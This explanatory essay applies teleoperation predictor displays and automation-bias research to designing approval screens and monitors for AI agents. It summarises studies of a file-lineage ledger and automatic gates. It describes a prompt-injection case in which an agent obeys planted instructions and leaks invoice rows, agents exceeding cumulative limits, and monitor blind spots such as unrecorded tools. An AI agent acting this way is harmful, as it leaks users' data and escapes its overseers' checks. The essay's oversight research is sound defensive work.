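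### Driving with a predicted view

A vehicle at speed can't stop after every correction. In *Evaluation of a Predictor Based Framework in High-Speed Teleoperated Military UGVs*, Zheng, Brudnak and colleagues tested prediction on people driving a simulated military truck by remote control. The drivers had to follow the centreline of a winding 810-metre track as quickly and closely as possible, with a total delay of about 0.9 seconds. They saw the road from the truck's predicted position instead of a drawing over old video.

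The simpler of two predictors used no model of the truck. It extended the latest data on the truck's position, speed and heading, and kept correcting itself:

rate of change of forecast = latest reported rate + λ × (latest reported value − forecast for that same moment)

If a report gives the truck's heading as 12 degrees and the forecast for that moment was 10, the predictor raises its current forecast. The constant λ sets the strength of this correction. With a constant delay, λ has the same upper limit as the operator's K, π/(2d), because the predictor is also correcting an error after a delay. To keep the forecast accurate, Zheng and colleagues compensated for only 0.3 seconds of the 0.6-second delay in the truck's reports. The other predictor added a simple model of how the truck's heading responds to the steering wheel.

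The table gives averages for the 19 drivers when the delay was constant. The middle column shows how far they strayed from the centreline, measured as the area between it and the truck's path.

| Condition | Time | Area off the centreline | Average steering angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 60.1 s | 627 m² | 36.6° |
| Delay, no prediction | 63.4 s | 1,359 m² | 44.7° |
| Delay, simpler predictor | 62.8 s | 1,098 m² | 39.6° |
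| Delay, steering model added | 61.8 s | 936 m² | 39.0° |

The delay barely slowed the drivers but more than doubled their error. The better predictor removed over half of the added error, and both predictors produced statistically significant improvements on all three measures. Results were similar when the delay varied slightly. Weaker drivers did not consistently gain more than stronger ones.

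The conditions were favourable, however. Zheng and colleagues excluded three of the 22 participants, two because they could not manage the task after an hour of training and one for driving too slowly. The drivers also knew which condition they were in. Most importantly, the computer already contained the whole track, so it could draw the exact view from any predicted position. On a real vehicle, software would have to construct that view from an old camera image, which might not show a person about to step into the road.

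### Free movement and contact

In *Space teleoperation through time delay*, Sheridan (1993) reviewed 30 years of research and concluded that predictive displays work well for "free positioning", which means moving an arm through open space. He recommended other methods once the arm touches something.

A small error in the model matters much more on contact than in open space. Suppose the model places a metal panel 2 mm further away than it is. Nobody would notice while the gripper is in open space. But if the operator moves the drawn gripper up to the surface of the modelled panel, the real gripper's commanded position is 2 mm inside the metal. If the arm and panel together resist with 50 newtons per millimetre, the gripper presses with 100 newtons, roughly the weight of a 10 kg object, while the drawing shows a gentle touch. To predict the force, the model would need the panel's exact position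 and stiffness, as well as the friction if the part slides.

The delay makes a bad contact last longer. Paul, Funda and colleagues (1991) explain in *Model Based Teleoperation to Eliminate Feedback Delay* that an operator who sees the arm touch an object and stops will already have sent several more seconds of movement. Similarly, when an operator sees that a glass is full and tips the bottle back, the liquid keeps flowing for the length of the delay.

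Video doesn't show force well either. Black's students sometimes pressed the gripper so hard against the table that it could no longer move sideways, and they couldn't tell how hard they were pressing. According to Sheridan's chapter, continuously feeding the force back to the operator's hand makes a delayed system unstable. The push arrives late and moves the operator's hand, which sends the arm another unwanted command.

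Sheridan's 1993 review recommends local impedance control for contact. A controller at the remote site measures the force and lets the arm give way like a spring, without waiting for the operator. Engineers can combine this with wave transformations, which recode the force and speed signals so that the delay does not destabilise the control loop. These approaches can work over long delays. *Towards Supervising Remote Dexterous Robots Across Time Delay*, by Hambuchen, Bluethmann and colleagues, describes a 1999 satellite experiment in which operators with force feedback put a peg in a hole despite a seven-second delay.

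### Sending a goal instead of a movement

Supervisory control hands the whole correction loop to the remote machine. The operator sends a goal, such as "grasp the block and lift it", and a computer beside the arm uses its own sensors to carry it out. The operator then waits once per goal instead of once per correction. Sheridan considers this an option whenever a task is predictable enough, and expects the range of such tasks to grow as sensors and models improve.

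McCandlish tested an early version with two students. They could switch on automatic routines to grasp and lift the block, find the hole, and lower and release the block. With a 12.8-second delay, the students sent about a third fewer commands than under manual control. But one took 207 seconds with the routines and 210 without them, and the other took 286 seconds, compared with 230 in the earlier manual trials. They found the work easier but still waited to confirm that each routine had done what they intended. With no delay, the task took roughly 50% longer with the routines than without them.

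Later technology did save time. Hambuchen and colleagues compared manual and automatic control of Robonaut, a humanoid NASA robot, as it grasped a fixed handrail. An operator using only vision took 25 seconds without a delay and 48 seconds with a two-second delay. The extra 23 seconds equal about 11 or 12 two-second pauses. Working automatically with its own cameras and force sensors, the robot took 35 seconds. Its peak force on the rail was 28 newtons, compared with 137 for the operator with the delay and 117 without it.

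Supervisory control can also include a forecast. Paul and colleagues proposed letting the operator work in a simulation, where a motorised control would make the surfaces feel solid. Software would turn the operator's movements into instructions such as "move along this surface until you reach the corner", which the remote arm would carry out some seconds later. If the real arm got stuck, the simulation would return to that point so the operator could try something else. With any long forecast, the operator may go on working in a simulated world that no longer matches the real one. Returning the simulation to the point of failure addresses this problem, but they had not yet built that part in 1991.

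Sheridan's chapter describes a simpler arrangement, in which the operator first tries a manoeuvre on the model, as in the off-line mode of Kelley's display. He considers the overlay drawing suitable only for direct control, because a supervisor isn't steering moment by moment. An AI agent also closes its own control loop, so a consequence preview is more like this trial run than the drawing over the video.

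### Which conditions hold for a software agent

The overlay relied on conditions that only partly hold for someone overseeing a software agent. One is an accurate model, which the overlay had because the arm's position follows from the commands and the known lengths and angles of its parts. A dry run can predict many of the direct effects of software just as well if its records are accurate. Grigorev's state file was outdated and did not match the real system.

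Effects on other programs and people are more like contact. In the `exports-old` example, removing 4,000 files is the free movement, and the invoicing program's search for its missing tax tables is the contact. A preview that omits one program among dozens is only slightly incomplete, but the consequences may be large. As with the robot, a safeguard at the point of contact can help even when the forecast is wrong. For example, the invoicing program could stop and raise an alarm if its tax tables are missing, instead of sending invoices without tax.

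The manipulator's operator also chooses every command, so if they push the control to the right and the drawing moves left, they know something is wrong. The overseer of an agent doesn't have this check because the agent chose the action, and the overseer may be seeing both the proposal and its predicted result for the first time. Someone who knows the system well can still spot an absurd forecast, as Grigorev did with Terraform's first list. The agent's choices also limit how far ahead a preview can extend. A preview of one proposed action covers a known command, as the drawing does, but forecasting the next 20 steps requires guessing what the agent will do after it sees each result.

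The biggest difference is how soon a prediction can be checked. With a three-second delay, the operator can compare the drawing with the video hundreds of times an hour, and so quickly learns how far to trust the drawing. An overseer may see the result of a test run within a minute, but the missing tax tables would not cause a failure until the invoicing program ran that night, and a program that reads the folder once a quarter might not fail for three months. If the overseer refuses the action, the forecast may never be tested, so someone who refuses every deletion that comes with a warning will not learn from those decisions how many of the warnings were false.

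Overseers can sometimes move and wait too. The overseer could have the agent rename `exports-old`, wait for the nightly invoices and delete the folder the next day if nothing has failed. The same formula gives the time required. Testing 40 folders would take 40 nights one at a time, or one night if the agent renamed them all at once. But if something broke after renaming them all, somebody would have to work out which folder was responsible. Neither plan would catch the quarterly program unless the overseer waited up to three months. A preview is most valuable when the wait would be this long, but any error in it would then also take longest to discover.

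## Cockpit traffic displays when the forecast is sometimes wrong

The operator of a remote arm sends every command that the forecast depends on, but a pilot avoiding another aircraft also needs to know what that aircraft will do. In the 1990s the US aviation authorities were studying "free flight", a plan to let pilots choose their own routes and take over air traffic controllers' job of keeping aircraft apart. Pilots would need a traffic display for this, and researchers at the University of Illinois tested whether it should include predictions, then made some of the predictions wrong.

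### Predicting the other aircraft

In *Predictive Features of a Cockpit Traffic Display* (Wickens and Morphew, 1997), flight instructors flew a desktop simulator towards a waypoint at 325 knots and 10,000 feet while another aircraft, the intruder, crossed their airspace. They had to keep the intruder out of a protected zone extending 3 miles horizontally and 1,500 feet above and below their own aircraft. They could turn, climb, descend or change speed, but were told to stray from the planned flight as little as possible.

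All three displays in the study drew a line from the nose of the pilot's own aircraft, showing where it would go in the next 45 seconds if nothing changed. At 325 knots that is about 4 nautical miles. The baseline display showed only the intruder's present position. A second display added a 45-second line for the intruder. The third also had a "threat vector", a line as long as the radius of the protected zone. It started from the point on the pilot's own path where the two aircraft would be closest, and pointed towards the intruder. If its tip touched the intruder's predicted path, the aircraft were on course for a conflict, and both lit up on the screen.

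The threat vector replaces a calculation that is hard to do by eye. If **p** is the intruder's position relative to the pilot and **v** is its relative velocity, the two are closest after:

t = −(**p** · **v**) / |**v**|²

Suppose the pilot is flying north at 325 knots, and the intruder is 4 miles to the east and 2 miles to the north, flying west at the same speed and height. The aircraft are about 4.5 miles apart, which looks safe. But in 33 seconds they will be only 1.4 miles apart, well inside the protected zone.

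Wickens and Morphew also tested whether the extra lines kept pilots looking at the display for too long. A strip across the top of the screen stood in for the view out of the window, and faint marks appeared in it at random. Pilots could see a mark only by looking straight at it, and they pressed a key when they saw one.

The abstract lists 18 pilots, but the method section lists 15. The statistics support 15. When every pilot uses all three displays, the second number in F(2, 28) should be 2 × (number of pilots − 1), which is 28 for 15 pilots and 34 for 18. The F values in the table compare the differences between displays with ordinary variation, so a larger F is stronger evidence of a real effect.

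| Measure | With more prediction | F(2, 28) | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted conflicts | Fewer | 19.28 | < 0.01 |
| Actual conflicts | Fewer | 3.01 | 0.09 |
| Overall workload, as rated by pilots | Lower | 3.08 | 0.08 |
| Mental demand, one part of the workload rating | Lower | 9.39 | < 0.01 |

The strongest safety result is for predicted conflicts, when the two aircraft were on course to come too close. The third display lit up at exactly those moments, so pilots were partly responding to the event that the researchers were counting. Actual conflicts matter more, and the evidence that predictions reduced them is not statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

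Most of the drop in workload came from adding the intruder's line. The threat vector reduced mental demand further, but with it pilots turned more and flew longer routes than with the intruder's line alone. With every display, pilots caught about 70 per cent of the marks and took about 4.1 seconds to notice them, so the predictions had no measurable effect on how much attention pilots paid to the window.

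The intruder aircraft never changed heading or speed, and the pilots knew this. Its predicted path was therefore always right, which it could not be if a real pilot were flying it.

### When the predicted path was wrong

Wickens, Gempler and Morphew (2000) removed that advantage in *Workload and Reliability of Predictor Displays in Aircraft Traffic Avoidance*. In their first experiment, predictions again improved performance and lowered workload, with no measurable increase in demands on attention. In the second, the predictions were occasionally wrong, but pilots could still see the actual positions of both aircraft.

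The errors somewhat worsened pilots' performance, particularly when the faulty prediction showed a more complex conflict. Pilots probably found these conflicts the hardest to work out from the aircraft's actual positions. The researchers took this decline as evidence that pilots were giving the prediction a substantial share of their attention.

Pilots knew how unreliable the prediction was and appeared to divide their attention fairly well between it and the actual positions, but they still made some errors. It makes sense to rely heavily on a forecast that is right nine times in ten, but people who do so will sometimes follow it when it is wrong.

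An overseer of an AI agent may face the same pattern. The overseer can easily check a forecast that nothing reads the `exports-old` folder against an access log. A forecast of the combined effect of 20 changes to a billing system is much harder to check, so the overseer is likely to rely on it more.

### Missing advice and wrong advice

People who have come to trust an aid often do worse than the pilots in the 2000 study, who expected errors. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews the experiments and finds that complacency appears when people have several tasks competing for their attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and practice alone does not eliminate it. Automation bias leads to omission errors, in which a person fails to act because the aid gave no warning, and commission errors, in which the person follows wrong advice.

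*Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015) compared two ways automation can fail. Participants ran a simulated environmental control system and had to diagnose its faults, some with an automated aid and some without. The aid worked perfectly for several trials and made diagnosis faster, more accurate and less tiring. Then, without warning, its advice disappeared for one group and was wrong for another.

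Both groups did worse, but wrong advice reduced accuracy much more than missing advice, which mainly slowed people down. This is probably because people can see when advice is missing, whereas wrong advice looks just like the correct advice they received before. This suggests that in a consequence preview, an empty box marked "no forecast available" is safer than a guess. Such a box does not help when a preview correctly lists one affected service but omits another, because nothing shows the overseer that the list is incomplete.

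Training can reduce one kind of error without reducing another. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 24 people on a similar simulation. During training, some saw the alarm system miss faults, while others were only told that it might. Those who had seen the misses later made fewer omission errors and were less complacent about the alarms, but they followed wrong diagnoses as often as the others did. Overseers might therefore need to practise with false forecasts as well as missing ones, though this experiment did not test that.

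Similar errors now occur with AI advice. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*, a medical review, reports that incorrect AI prompts in radiology and pathology increase false positives and lead clinicians to reverse their own correct diagnoses. Clinicians reading scans can at least see the scan, while people checking AI agents can feel sure of a decision without having seen the information it is based on.

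### Why stronger automation can fail harder

The harm from a failure also depends on how much of the work the machine was doing. In *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, a talk for NASA, Wickens (2021) sums this up as "the higher the tree, the harder it falls". The tree's height is the degree of automation, which rises when a machine goes from describing a situation to recommending an action, and again when it carries out the action itself. A traffic display that shows all nearby aircraft has a low degree of automation, and one that displays a command to climb has a high degree.

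Wickens cites a meta-analysis in which a higher degree of automation went with better routine performance but worse performance when the automation failed. People also knew less about what was going on when more was automated, which may explain why they did worse after a failure. The effect on awareness was weak, however, and a correlation across studies can't show that lower awareness caused the worse performance. Researchers still disagree about whether the trade-off holds in complex workplaces.

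One experiment used a simulated robotic arm that had to move past obstacles. After several hours of practice, participants steered by hand, steered with the help of a line showing the recommended path, or supervised an autopilot that followed the line. Everything worked for six trials. On the seventh, the coordinates were wrong and the line led into a table. The people steering by hand also received wrong coordinates, and the proximity warning failed.

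The autopilot gave the best results on the routine trials and the worst on the seventh. The line alone also improved routine performance, and it did little harm when it was wrong. This is encouraging for consequence previews, which describe what will happen and leave the choice to the overseer. But someone steering an arm can stop when it nears the table, while an overseer often can't stop an action once it is under way. And an overseer who approves whatever the preview describes as harmless is treating the description as a recommendation.

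A second experiment tested a remedy, a side view showing the aircraft's heights. An ordinary radar screen shows traffic from above, which makes conflicts between climbing and descending aircraft hard to see. The 48 participants all had air traffic control experience and used an aid that recommended how to keep aircraft apart. Half of them also had the side view. After several blocks of perfect advice, the aid recommended a manoeuvre that would send an aircraft into the path of a third one.

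The first bad recommendation sharply reduced the share of conflicts that participants resolved. The drop was much smaller for those with the side view, who also did slightly better when the advice was right. The side view gave them the information they needed to judge the advice for themselves. For the `exports-old` deletion, the equivalent would be to show the access log beside the forecast, so the overseer doesn't have to look for it.

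### The 70 per cent threshold

An aid that sometimes fails can still be better than none. Xu, Wickens and Rantanen (2007, *Effects of conflict alerting system reliability and task difficulty*) asked 24 pilots to estimate where and when an intruding aircraft would pass closest, with alerts that were correct 83 per cent of the time. About half of the pilots relied on the alerts and did better than similar pilots without them, but only on difficult problems, and the other half did not benefit.

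Wickens and Dixon (2007) estimated how reliable an aid must be before it helps. They combined 35 comparisons from 16 studies, according to *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012), a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration. They scored most comparisons 1 if people did significantly better with the aid, −1 if they did significantly worse, and 0 if there was no clear difference. Reliability was the share of all cases in which the aid correctly gave a warning or correctly gave none. A straight line fitted to the scores crossed zero at 70 per cent reliability, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 63 to 77.

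The figure has become a rule of thumb. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, for example, puts the critical threshold at 70 to 75 per cent. Rein and colleagues repeated the analysis using the size of each difference instead of a score. They dropped studies without a proper comparison and added three others, leaving 34 comparisons from 12 studies. The new threshold was 65 per cent, but the confidence interval ran from 39 to 72.

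Even that range depends on very little evidence of harm. Only two of the 12 studies found any comparison in which people did worse with an aid, and both came from the same research group and used similar flying tasks. The other ten studies contain no crossing point.

Results also varied widely between tasks. Students searching images for targets did much better with an aid that was 75 per cent reliable, while people operating simulated drones gained nothing from one that was 80 per cent reliable. Certified air traffic controllers got no clear benefit at 67 per cent reliability and a moderate benefit at 75 per cent. In all of these studies, people could see the raw information and knew the aid might be wrong, but neither is guaranteed for someone reading an AI-written forecast.

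A single percentage also doesn't show which errors the aid makes. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful. A preview that always forecasts "no harm" is 99 per cent reliable but useless. A preview that flags nine of the harmful actions (90 per cent recall) and 99 harmless ones is only 90 per cent reliable, but it would be far more useful. Rein and colleagues had this problem with software that predicts aircraft conflicts. Its reliability was above their 65 per cent threshold if they counted every pair of aircraft it had rightly ignored, and below it if they counted none.

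In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, Wickens and Colcombe tested how much the type of alert error matters. Student pilots kept a cursor on target with a joystick while watching a traffic display for conflicts. In one experiment, misses and false alarms were equally common. In another, with 12 different pilots, there were four false alarms for every miss. The alerts in the two experiments were about equally good at telling conflicts from safe passes.

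The pilots who received more false alarms were much better at detecting conflicts, scoring 3.38 on a standard measure of sensitivity, compared with 1.89. They also kept the cursor closer to its target, probably because they trusted the alerts enough to look away from the traffic. Wickens and Colcombe could not fully explain why detection improved so much. They also warn against applying the result to systems where most alerts are false, since about 70 per cent of the alerts in this experiment were true.

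### How reliable a preview has to be

The threshold for any particular decision depends on what a right forecast gains and what a wrong one loses. Let G be the average gain from a correct forecast, compared with deciding without one, and L the average loss from a wrong forecast. If the forecast is right with probability r, its expected value is:

rG − (1 − r)L

This is positive when r(G + L) is greater than L, so the preview pays when:

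r > L / (G + L)

The experiments allow a rough estimate of G and L. Rein and colleagues fitted the line 7.11r − 4.64, measured in standard deviations of performance. The expected value above is (G + L)r − L, so the two match if L is 4.64 and G is 2.47. On that reading, a wrong answer lowered performance nearly twice as much as a right one raised it. The ratio is only an indication, because the data come from very different tasks and no aid was less than 60 per cent reliable.

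Suppose an agent wants to move old photographs into an archive folder. A correct preview saves the overseer six minutes of checking, but after a wrong one the overseer spends four minutes moving the photographs back. Previews save time on average if more than 40 per cent of them are right (4 / (4 + 6)).

Suppose instead that the agent proposes to delete a database it describes as an unused copy. A correct forecast of "no harm" saves ten minutes. If the forecast is wrong, the company loses its only customer records and spends 500 hours, or 30,000 minutes, rebuilding what it can. The preview has to be right more than 99.967 per cent of the time (30,000 / 30,010), which allows about one error in 3,000 forecasts. Even if 99 per cent of deletions were harmless, a preview that always showed "no harm" would be accurate enough for the photographs but not for the database.

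Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a preview's error rate is below one in 3,000 would also take about 9,000 independent test forecasts, even if none of them were wrong. And if the records can't be rebuilt, L has no upper limit and no imperfect forecast is good enough to justify approval by itself.

Reducing the loss is often easier than improving the forecast. If the company keeps a backup it can restore in an hour, L falls from 30,000 minutes to 60, and the required reliability falls to about 86 per cent (60 / 70). Railway's 48-hour hold on deleted volumes has this effect for any mistake someone notices in time.

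The overseer can also reduce the average loss from L to (1 − c)L by catching a share c of the wrong forecasts before approving. If the checks took no extra time, catching half of the errors in the database example would allow one wrong forecast in about 1,500.

However, c is unlikely to stay the same as forecasts improve, because people check less when an aid rarely fails. A more accurate preview can therefore lead to more missed errors. Suppose, for illustration, that a preview is right 90 per cent of the time and its overseer catches 80 per cent of the errors. Out of 1,000 forecasts, 100 are wrong and the overseer misses 20 of them. If an upgrade makes the preview right 95 per cent of the time, but the overseer now catches only 40 per cent of the errors, 50 forecasts are wrong and the overseer misses 30.

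### Whether showing uncertainty helps

Marking the forecasts most likely to be wrong could show people which ones to check, but the evidence that this helps is mixed. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues recommend it because wrong advice did so much damage in their experiment, though they did not test it there.

Wickens and Colcombe gave each pilot two kinds of alert. One only warned of a conflict, while the other added a middle level, given as an amber border or the spoken words "traffic traffic", for aircraft that would pass 3 or 4 miles away. These were the hardest cases to judge, since 3 miles counted as a conflict and 4 did not. The researchers expected pilots to use the middle level to decide how urgently to look.

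The extra level brought no general benefit. In the first experiment, pilots detected conflicts no better with it, and their average error on the joystick task rose from 265 to 282. They responded faster with the extra level when the joystick task was easy, but slower when the task was hard. In the second experiment, the extra level made pilots less accurate at detecting conflicts when the joystick task was hard, and the amber version also slowed them down.

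Earlier research that Wickens and Colcombe cite was more favourable. In one experiment, graded alerts helped people with the task the alerts were about when their other task was difficult. In another, graded visual information made people more accurate at searching for targets, but they had no other task at the same time. Two earlier displays in this field had less favourable results. Showing a range of arrival times did not help Goillau's students overcome unreliable forecasts, and showing a robot's uncertainty did not further help the people monitoring it.

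Showing uncertainty therefore does not reliably improve how people use a forecast. Whether it helps probably depends on whether they have the time and information to act on it. An amber alert gives a busy pilot another thing to investigate without indicating how the doubtful case will turn out. The pilots in the 2000 study, who knew how often the prediction was wrong in general and could see the real positions, seem to have managed better.

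An overseer approving a deletion usually has more time than a pilot, but "70 per cent confident" still gives them nothing to check. A more useful note beside the `exports-old` forecast would be "The access log covers only 30 days, so programs that run once a quarter may be missing." The overseer could then ask the finance team whether anything reads the folder at the end of the quarter.

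## An approval screen that states the combined effect of an agent's steps

The note about the 30-day access log came from records rather than a forecast. Many harmful requests can be recognized with almost no forecasting, because what makes them harmful has already happened by the time the agent asks for approval. Grigorev's agent, for example, had swapped the state file before it proposed the `destroy` command. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) presents an approval screen designed for such cases, called the Cumulative Consent Ledger. It uses a record of the agent's earlier steps to show what the next step would complete.

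Commercial products offer less help. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) examined five commercial agents and found that most either prompt the user frequently or leave the decision to a model that the user can barely see or control. Users who get frequent prompts still judge each step separately.

### A permitted file sent to a permitted recipient

In Hossain and colleagues' main example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and allows it to send the results to an outside auditor, but "summary totals only". The agent reads a vendor's note containing planted instructions and follows them, copying raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`. It then asks to send `report.csv` to the auditor. The user has allowed the agent to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary, but the file contains the rows the user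 wanted to withhold.

This is a cumulative violation, which an overseer can recognise only by comparing the request with earlier events or checking where its files came from. A local violation is visible in the request itself. For example, if the agent had asked to send the file to a prohibited recipient, highlighting the address would have been enough to show the violation.

An agent can exceed a cumulative limit without any attacker being involved. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes a purchasing agent that may spend up to $100 at a time and $250 a day. It makes three purchases of $90, each within the $100 limit, and exceeds the daily limit by spending $270. In the paper's insurance example, an agent checks a customer's past losses of $210,000 against a $250,000 limit and lets the application through. A later document adds $75,000 in losses,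 which puts the total over the limit, but nothing repeats the check.

These cases need different records. The invoice example requires a history of the file, the purchases require a running total, and the insurance application requires another check after the last document arrives. A monitor that tracked only where files came from would let the third purchase through.

### Tracking what each file was made from

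The ledger's recorder logs the calls an agent actually makes, with their arguments and observed effects, and ignores the agent's own account of them. From this log, a monitor builds a graph of which files the agent copied or derived from which others. If the agent reads files z₁ to zₖ and then writes a new file z′, the new file inherits all of their sources:

L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ)

L is a file's lineage, the set of sources it was derived from. If the agent converts `report.csv` to a PDF and renames it, the PDF's lineage still includes the raw invoice rows.

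But the permitted summary also comes from the raw rows, which the agent has to add up, so a rule against any file with raw rows in its lineage would block the totals too. Hossain and colleagues' monitor has to track how the agent made the file as well as which data it used. That is fairly easy if a spreadsheet formula produced the totals. If a language model wrote the file after reading the rows, the log records the model's inputs, but someone still has to check the file itself.

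Keeping every source also marks more and more files as sensitive, a problem known as label creep. Gregory, Domico and colleagues simulated it in groups of agents that share information (*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, 2026). Each task had 20 tool calls, and an agent was marked once it encountered sensitive data. With four sensitive calls per task, routing everything through a central agent raised the share of marked calls by about 5 percentage points over an ideal arrangement. Better arrangements could only slow the spread, because marks were never removed.

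One way to remove marks is to estimate which inputs a model actually used. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this by measuring how strongly the model's internal attention draws on each input. In calls taken from open-source programs, 12 to 14 per cent of the inputs had no visible effect on the output. When set to miss about 1 per cent of the inputs that mattered, the tool cleared 44 to 66 per cent of those that did not. But the raw rows could be among the inputs it misses, and it can't solve the problem of the totals, because they do depend on the rows.

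### Allowed, violation or unknown

Before an action with outside consequences, the monitor works out the expected effect, such as "send the auditor a file derived from raw invoice rows", and compares it with the user's restrictions. It returns one of three verdicts:

- unknown, if the record behind the action is incomplete
- violation, if the expected effect breaks a restriction
- allowed, in all other cases

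The "unknown" verdict matters because an incomplete history can look like a clean one. If the agent creates an attachment with a program that the recorder does not cover, the log will contain no link between the attachment and the raw rows, even though the attachment may contain them.

Hossain and colleagues' rule checks for missing records first. A file with raw rows and one unrecorded source therefore counts as "unknown", even though the raw rows already break the restriction. An overseer needs to see both the violation and the missing record.

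More evidence can't always resolve an "unknown". *Runtime Verification* (2026), a set of lecture notes on monitoring software as it runs, describes records that remain inconclusive whatever happens next. Kurady and colleagues explain that this can happen in practice when one step deletes the evidence it was meant to set aside, because no later check can recover it. The ledger's "allowed" verdict covers only the action under review. For example, sending a file may be allowed now but forbidden after the agent adds ten rows to it.

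### Recording effects that a command does not show

A file's history is only as reliable as the record of what each command did. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) studied 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. They explain how an ordinary build command can run a script that is hidden in a downloaded component and that reads the user's private login key and changes the computer's settings. The approval prompt shows only the command, as with `npm test`.

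YoloFS is a file system that lets a command run but holds its changes aside until the user accepts them. The user can then review the actual changes instead of guessing them from the command. In 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents using YoloFS noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes looked to the agent like part of the job, so protection depended on the user rejecting them. Rejecting changes can't take back a secret that a program has already sent elsewhere, so YoloFS also controls which files a program may read.

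### What the ledger puts on the screen

The ledger's screen shows the user's original restriction word for word at the top. Below it, the file's history appears beside the exact tool, file and recipient in the request. The combined effect is stated just above the approval buttons, in a sentence that reads "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows" and another saying that the action would send it to the auditor. The screen highlights the two events behind this statement, and the overseer can open them.

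The overseer still has to compare the effect with the restriction, because the screen doesn't give a verdict. In Clark and colleagues' terms, it is a predictive display, not a command display. Its prediction horizon is a single step, since it forecasts only that sending the file will deliver it, not what the auditor might do with the rows.

### The study of 80 people

Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four screens. Each participant judged 12 proposals from an AI agent, half of them unsafe, in scenarios about email, shared documents and purchasing. This produced 960 decisions, with 120 on unsafe proposals and 120 on legitimate ones for each screen.

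The plain prompt gave a short description of the action. Another screen added the exact details of the request. The log added the user's restriction and every earlier event in the order they happened. The ledger contained the same facts as the log but linked them and stated their combined effect.

| Screen | Unsafe proposals approved | Legitimate proposals refused | Comprehension | Median time per decision |
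|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 55.0% | 8.3% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 10.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Log | 32.5% | 12.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Ledger | 24.2% | 14.2% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

The unsafe approval rate was 30.8 percentage points lower with the ledger than with the plain prompt. The log alone lowered it by 22.5 points, so nearly three quarters of the improvement came from giving people the facts. But participants with the log or the ledger took at least twice as long per decision as those with the plain prompt and rated the work as much more demanding.

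Participants' confidence also matched their accuracy best with the ledger, although other displays of agents' histories have raised false confidence.

### Whether organising the facts helped

The log and the ledger contained the same facts, so comparing them shows whether organisation helps. Participants approved 39 unsafe proposals with the log and 29 with the ledger, a difference of 8.3 percentage points. But each person judged six unsafe proposals, so the 240 decisions were not independent, and a few unusually trusting people in one group could produce much of the gap. Some scenarios may also have been easier than others.

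After allowing for this, Hossain and colleagues estimated a difference of −7.9 points, with a 95 per cent interval from −19.7 to 3.8. For every 100 unsafe proposals, organising the facts might prevent about 20 approvals, add about four, or do anything in between. If the probabilities follow a roughly normal curve, there is about a 90 per cent chance of some benefit. The ledger is therefore promising, but the result doesn't establish that organising the facts helped.

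If the true rates were 32.5 and 24.2 per cent, a larger study with about 76 people per screen would have an 80 per cent chance of finding a statistically significant difference. This calculation treats each person's six decisions as independent, so the study would need more people than that.

The other comparisons with the log are also uncertain. Comprehension was an estimated 5.1 points higher with the ledger (interval −4.1 to 14.8). Approval of legitimate proposals was an estimated 1.7 points lower (interval −10.9 to 7.5), so a substantial increase in wrongful refusals remains possible. The clearest gain was in speed, with decisions about 5.4 seconds faster (interval 0.1 to 11.0).

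Participants approved fewer cumulative violations with the ledger (22 of 80, against 29 of 80 with the log) and fewer local ones (7 of 40 against 10 of 40). But when a violation depended on a chain of several steps, they approved 7 of 30 with each screen. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may be too short to explain such a chain. Suppose raw rows go into a spreadsheet, then a chart, then a slide presentation. "The presentation was built from raw rows" is true, but the overseer can't tell from it whether the rows are still readable in the finished slides. A diagram of the steps might help.

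Another possible explanation is that the ledger had less room to reduce approvals of these multi-step violations, because people with the log approved only 23 per cent of them, compared with 32.5 per cent of all unsafe proposals. With 30 decisions per screen, two or three different answers would have changed the result.

### Using the monitor as an automatic gate

The study assumed that every statement on the ledger's screen was correct. Hossain and colleagues tested how often the monitor produced the right verdict, without human reviewers, on 120 scripted violations and 120 legitimate actions. It flagged 107 of the violations, returned "unknown" for six and allowed seven. Counting the unknowns as misses, its recall was 89.2 per cent overall, with 95.0 per cent for local violations and 86.2 per cent for cumulative ones.

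These misses would make the ledger less effective in practice. If overseers approved the unflagged violations as often as people approved unsafe proposals with the plain prompt, the unsafe approval rate would rise from 24.2 to about 27.5 per cent. It could rise further if an incomplete history reassured overseers, as wrong advice reassured participants in the automation bias experiments.

The monitor's recall for cumulative violations fell to 60.0 per cent without the links between files, to 20.0 per cent without any memory of earlier steps, and to 37.5 per cent without the user's own restriction to compare against. Removing the restriction also tripled the number of false alerts. A general warning about "sensitive data" would therefore be a poor substitute for knowing what this user prohibited.

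Hossain and colleagues also used the monitor as a gate that blocked every "violation" and "unknown" without asking anyone. They tested it on two small open models, with 120 malicious and 120 legitimate runs for each model and setting.

| Agent | Gate | Runs with unsafe effects | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Off | 52 of 120 | 104 of 120 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | On | 6 of 120 | 100 of 120 |
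| Qwen3-8B | Off | 58 of 120 | 110 of 120 |
| Qwen3-8B | On | 7 of 120 | 106 of 120 |

The gate prevented about 88 per cent of the unsafe effects for each agent, but each agent completed four fewer legitimate tasks because of it. Both models are far weaker than current commercial agents, which can work for longer and may find more ways to act that a recorder doesn't cover. Such gaps matter because the gate was much more disruptive when only part of the activity was recorded, with agents completing 76.7 per cent of legitimate tasks.

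### Which decisions need a person

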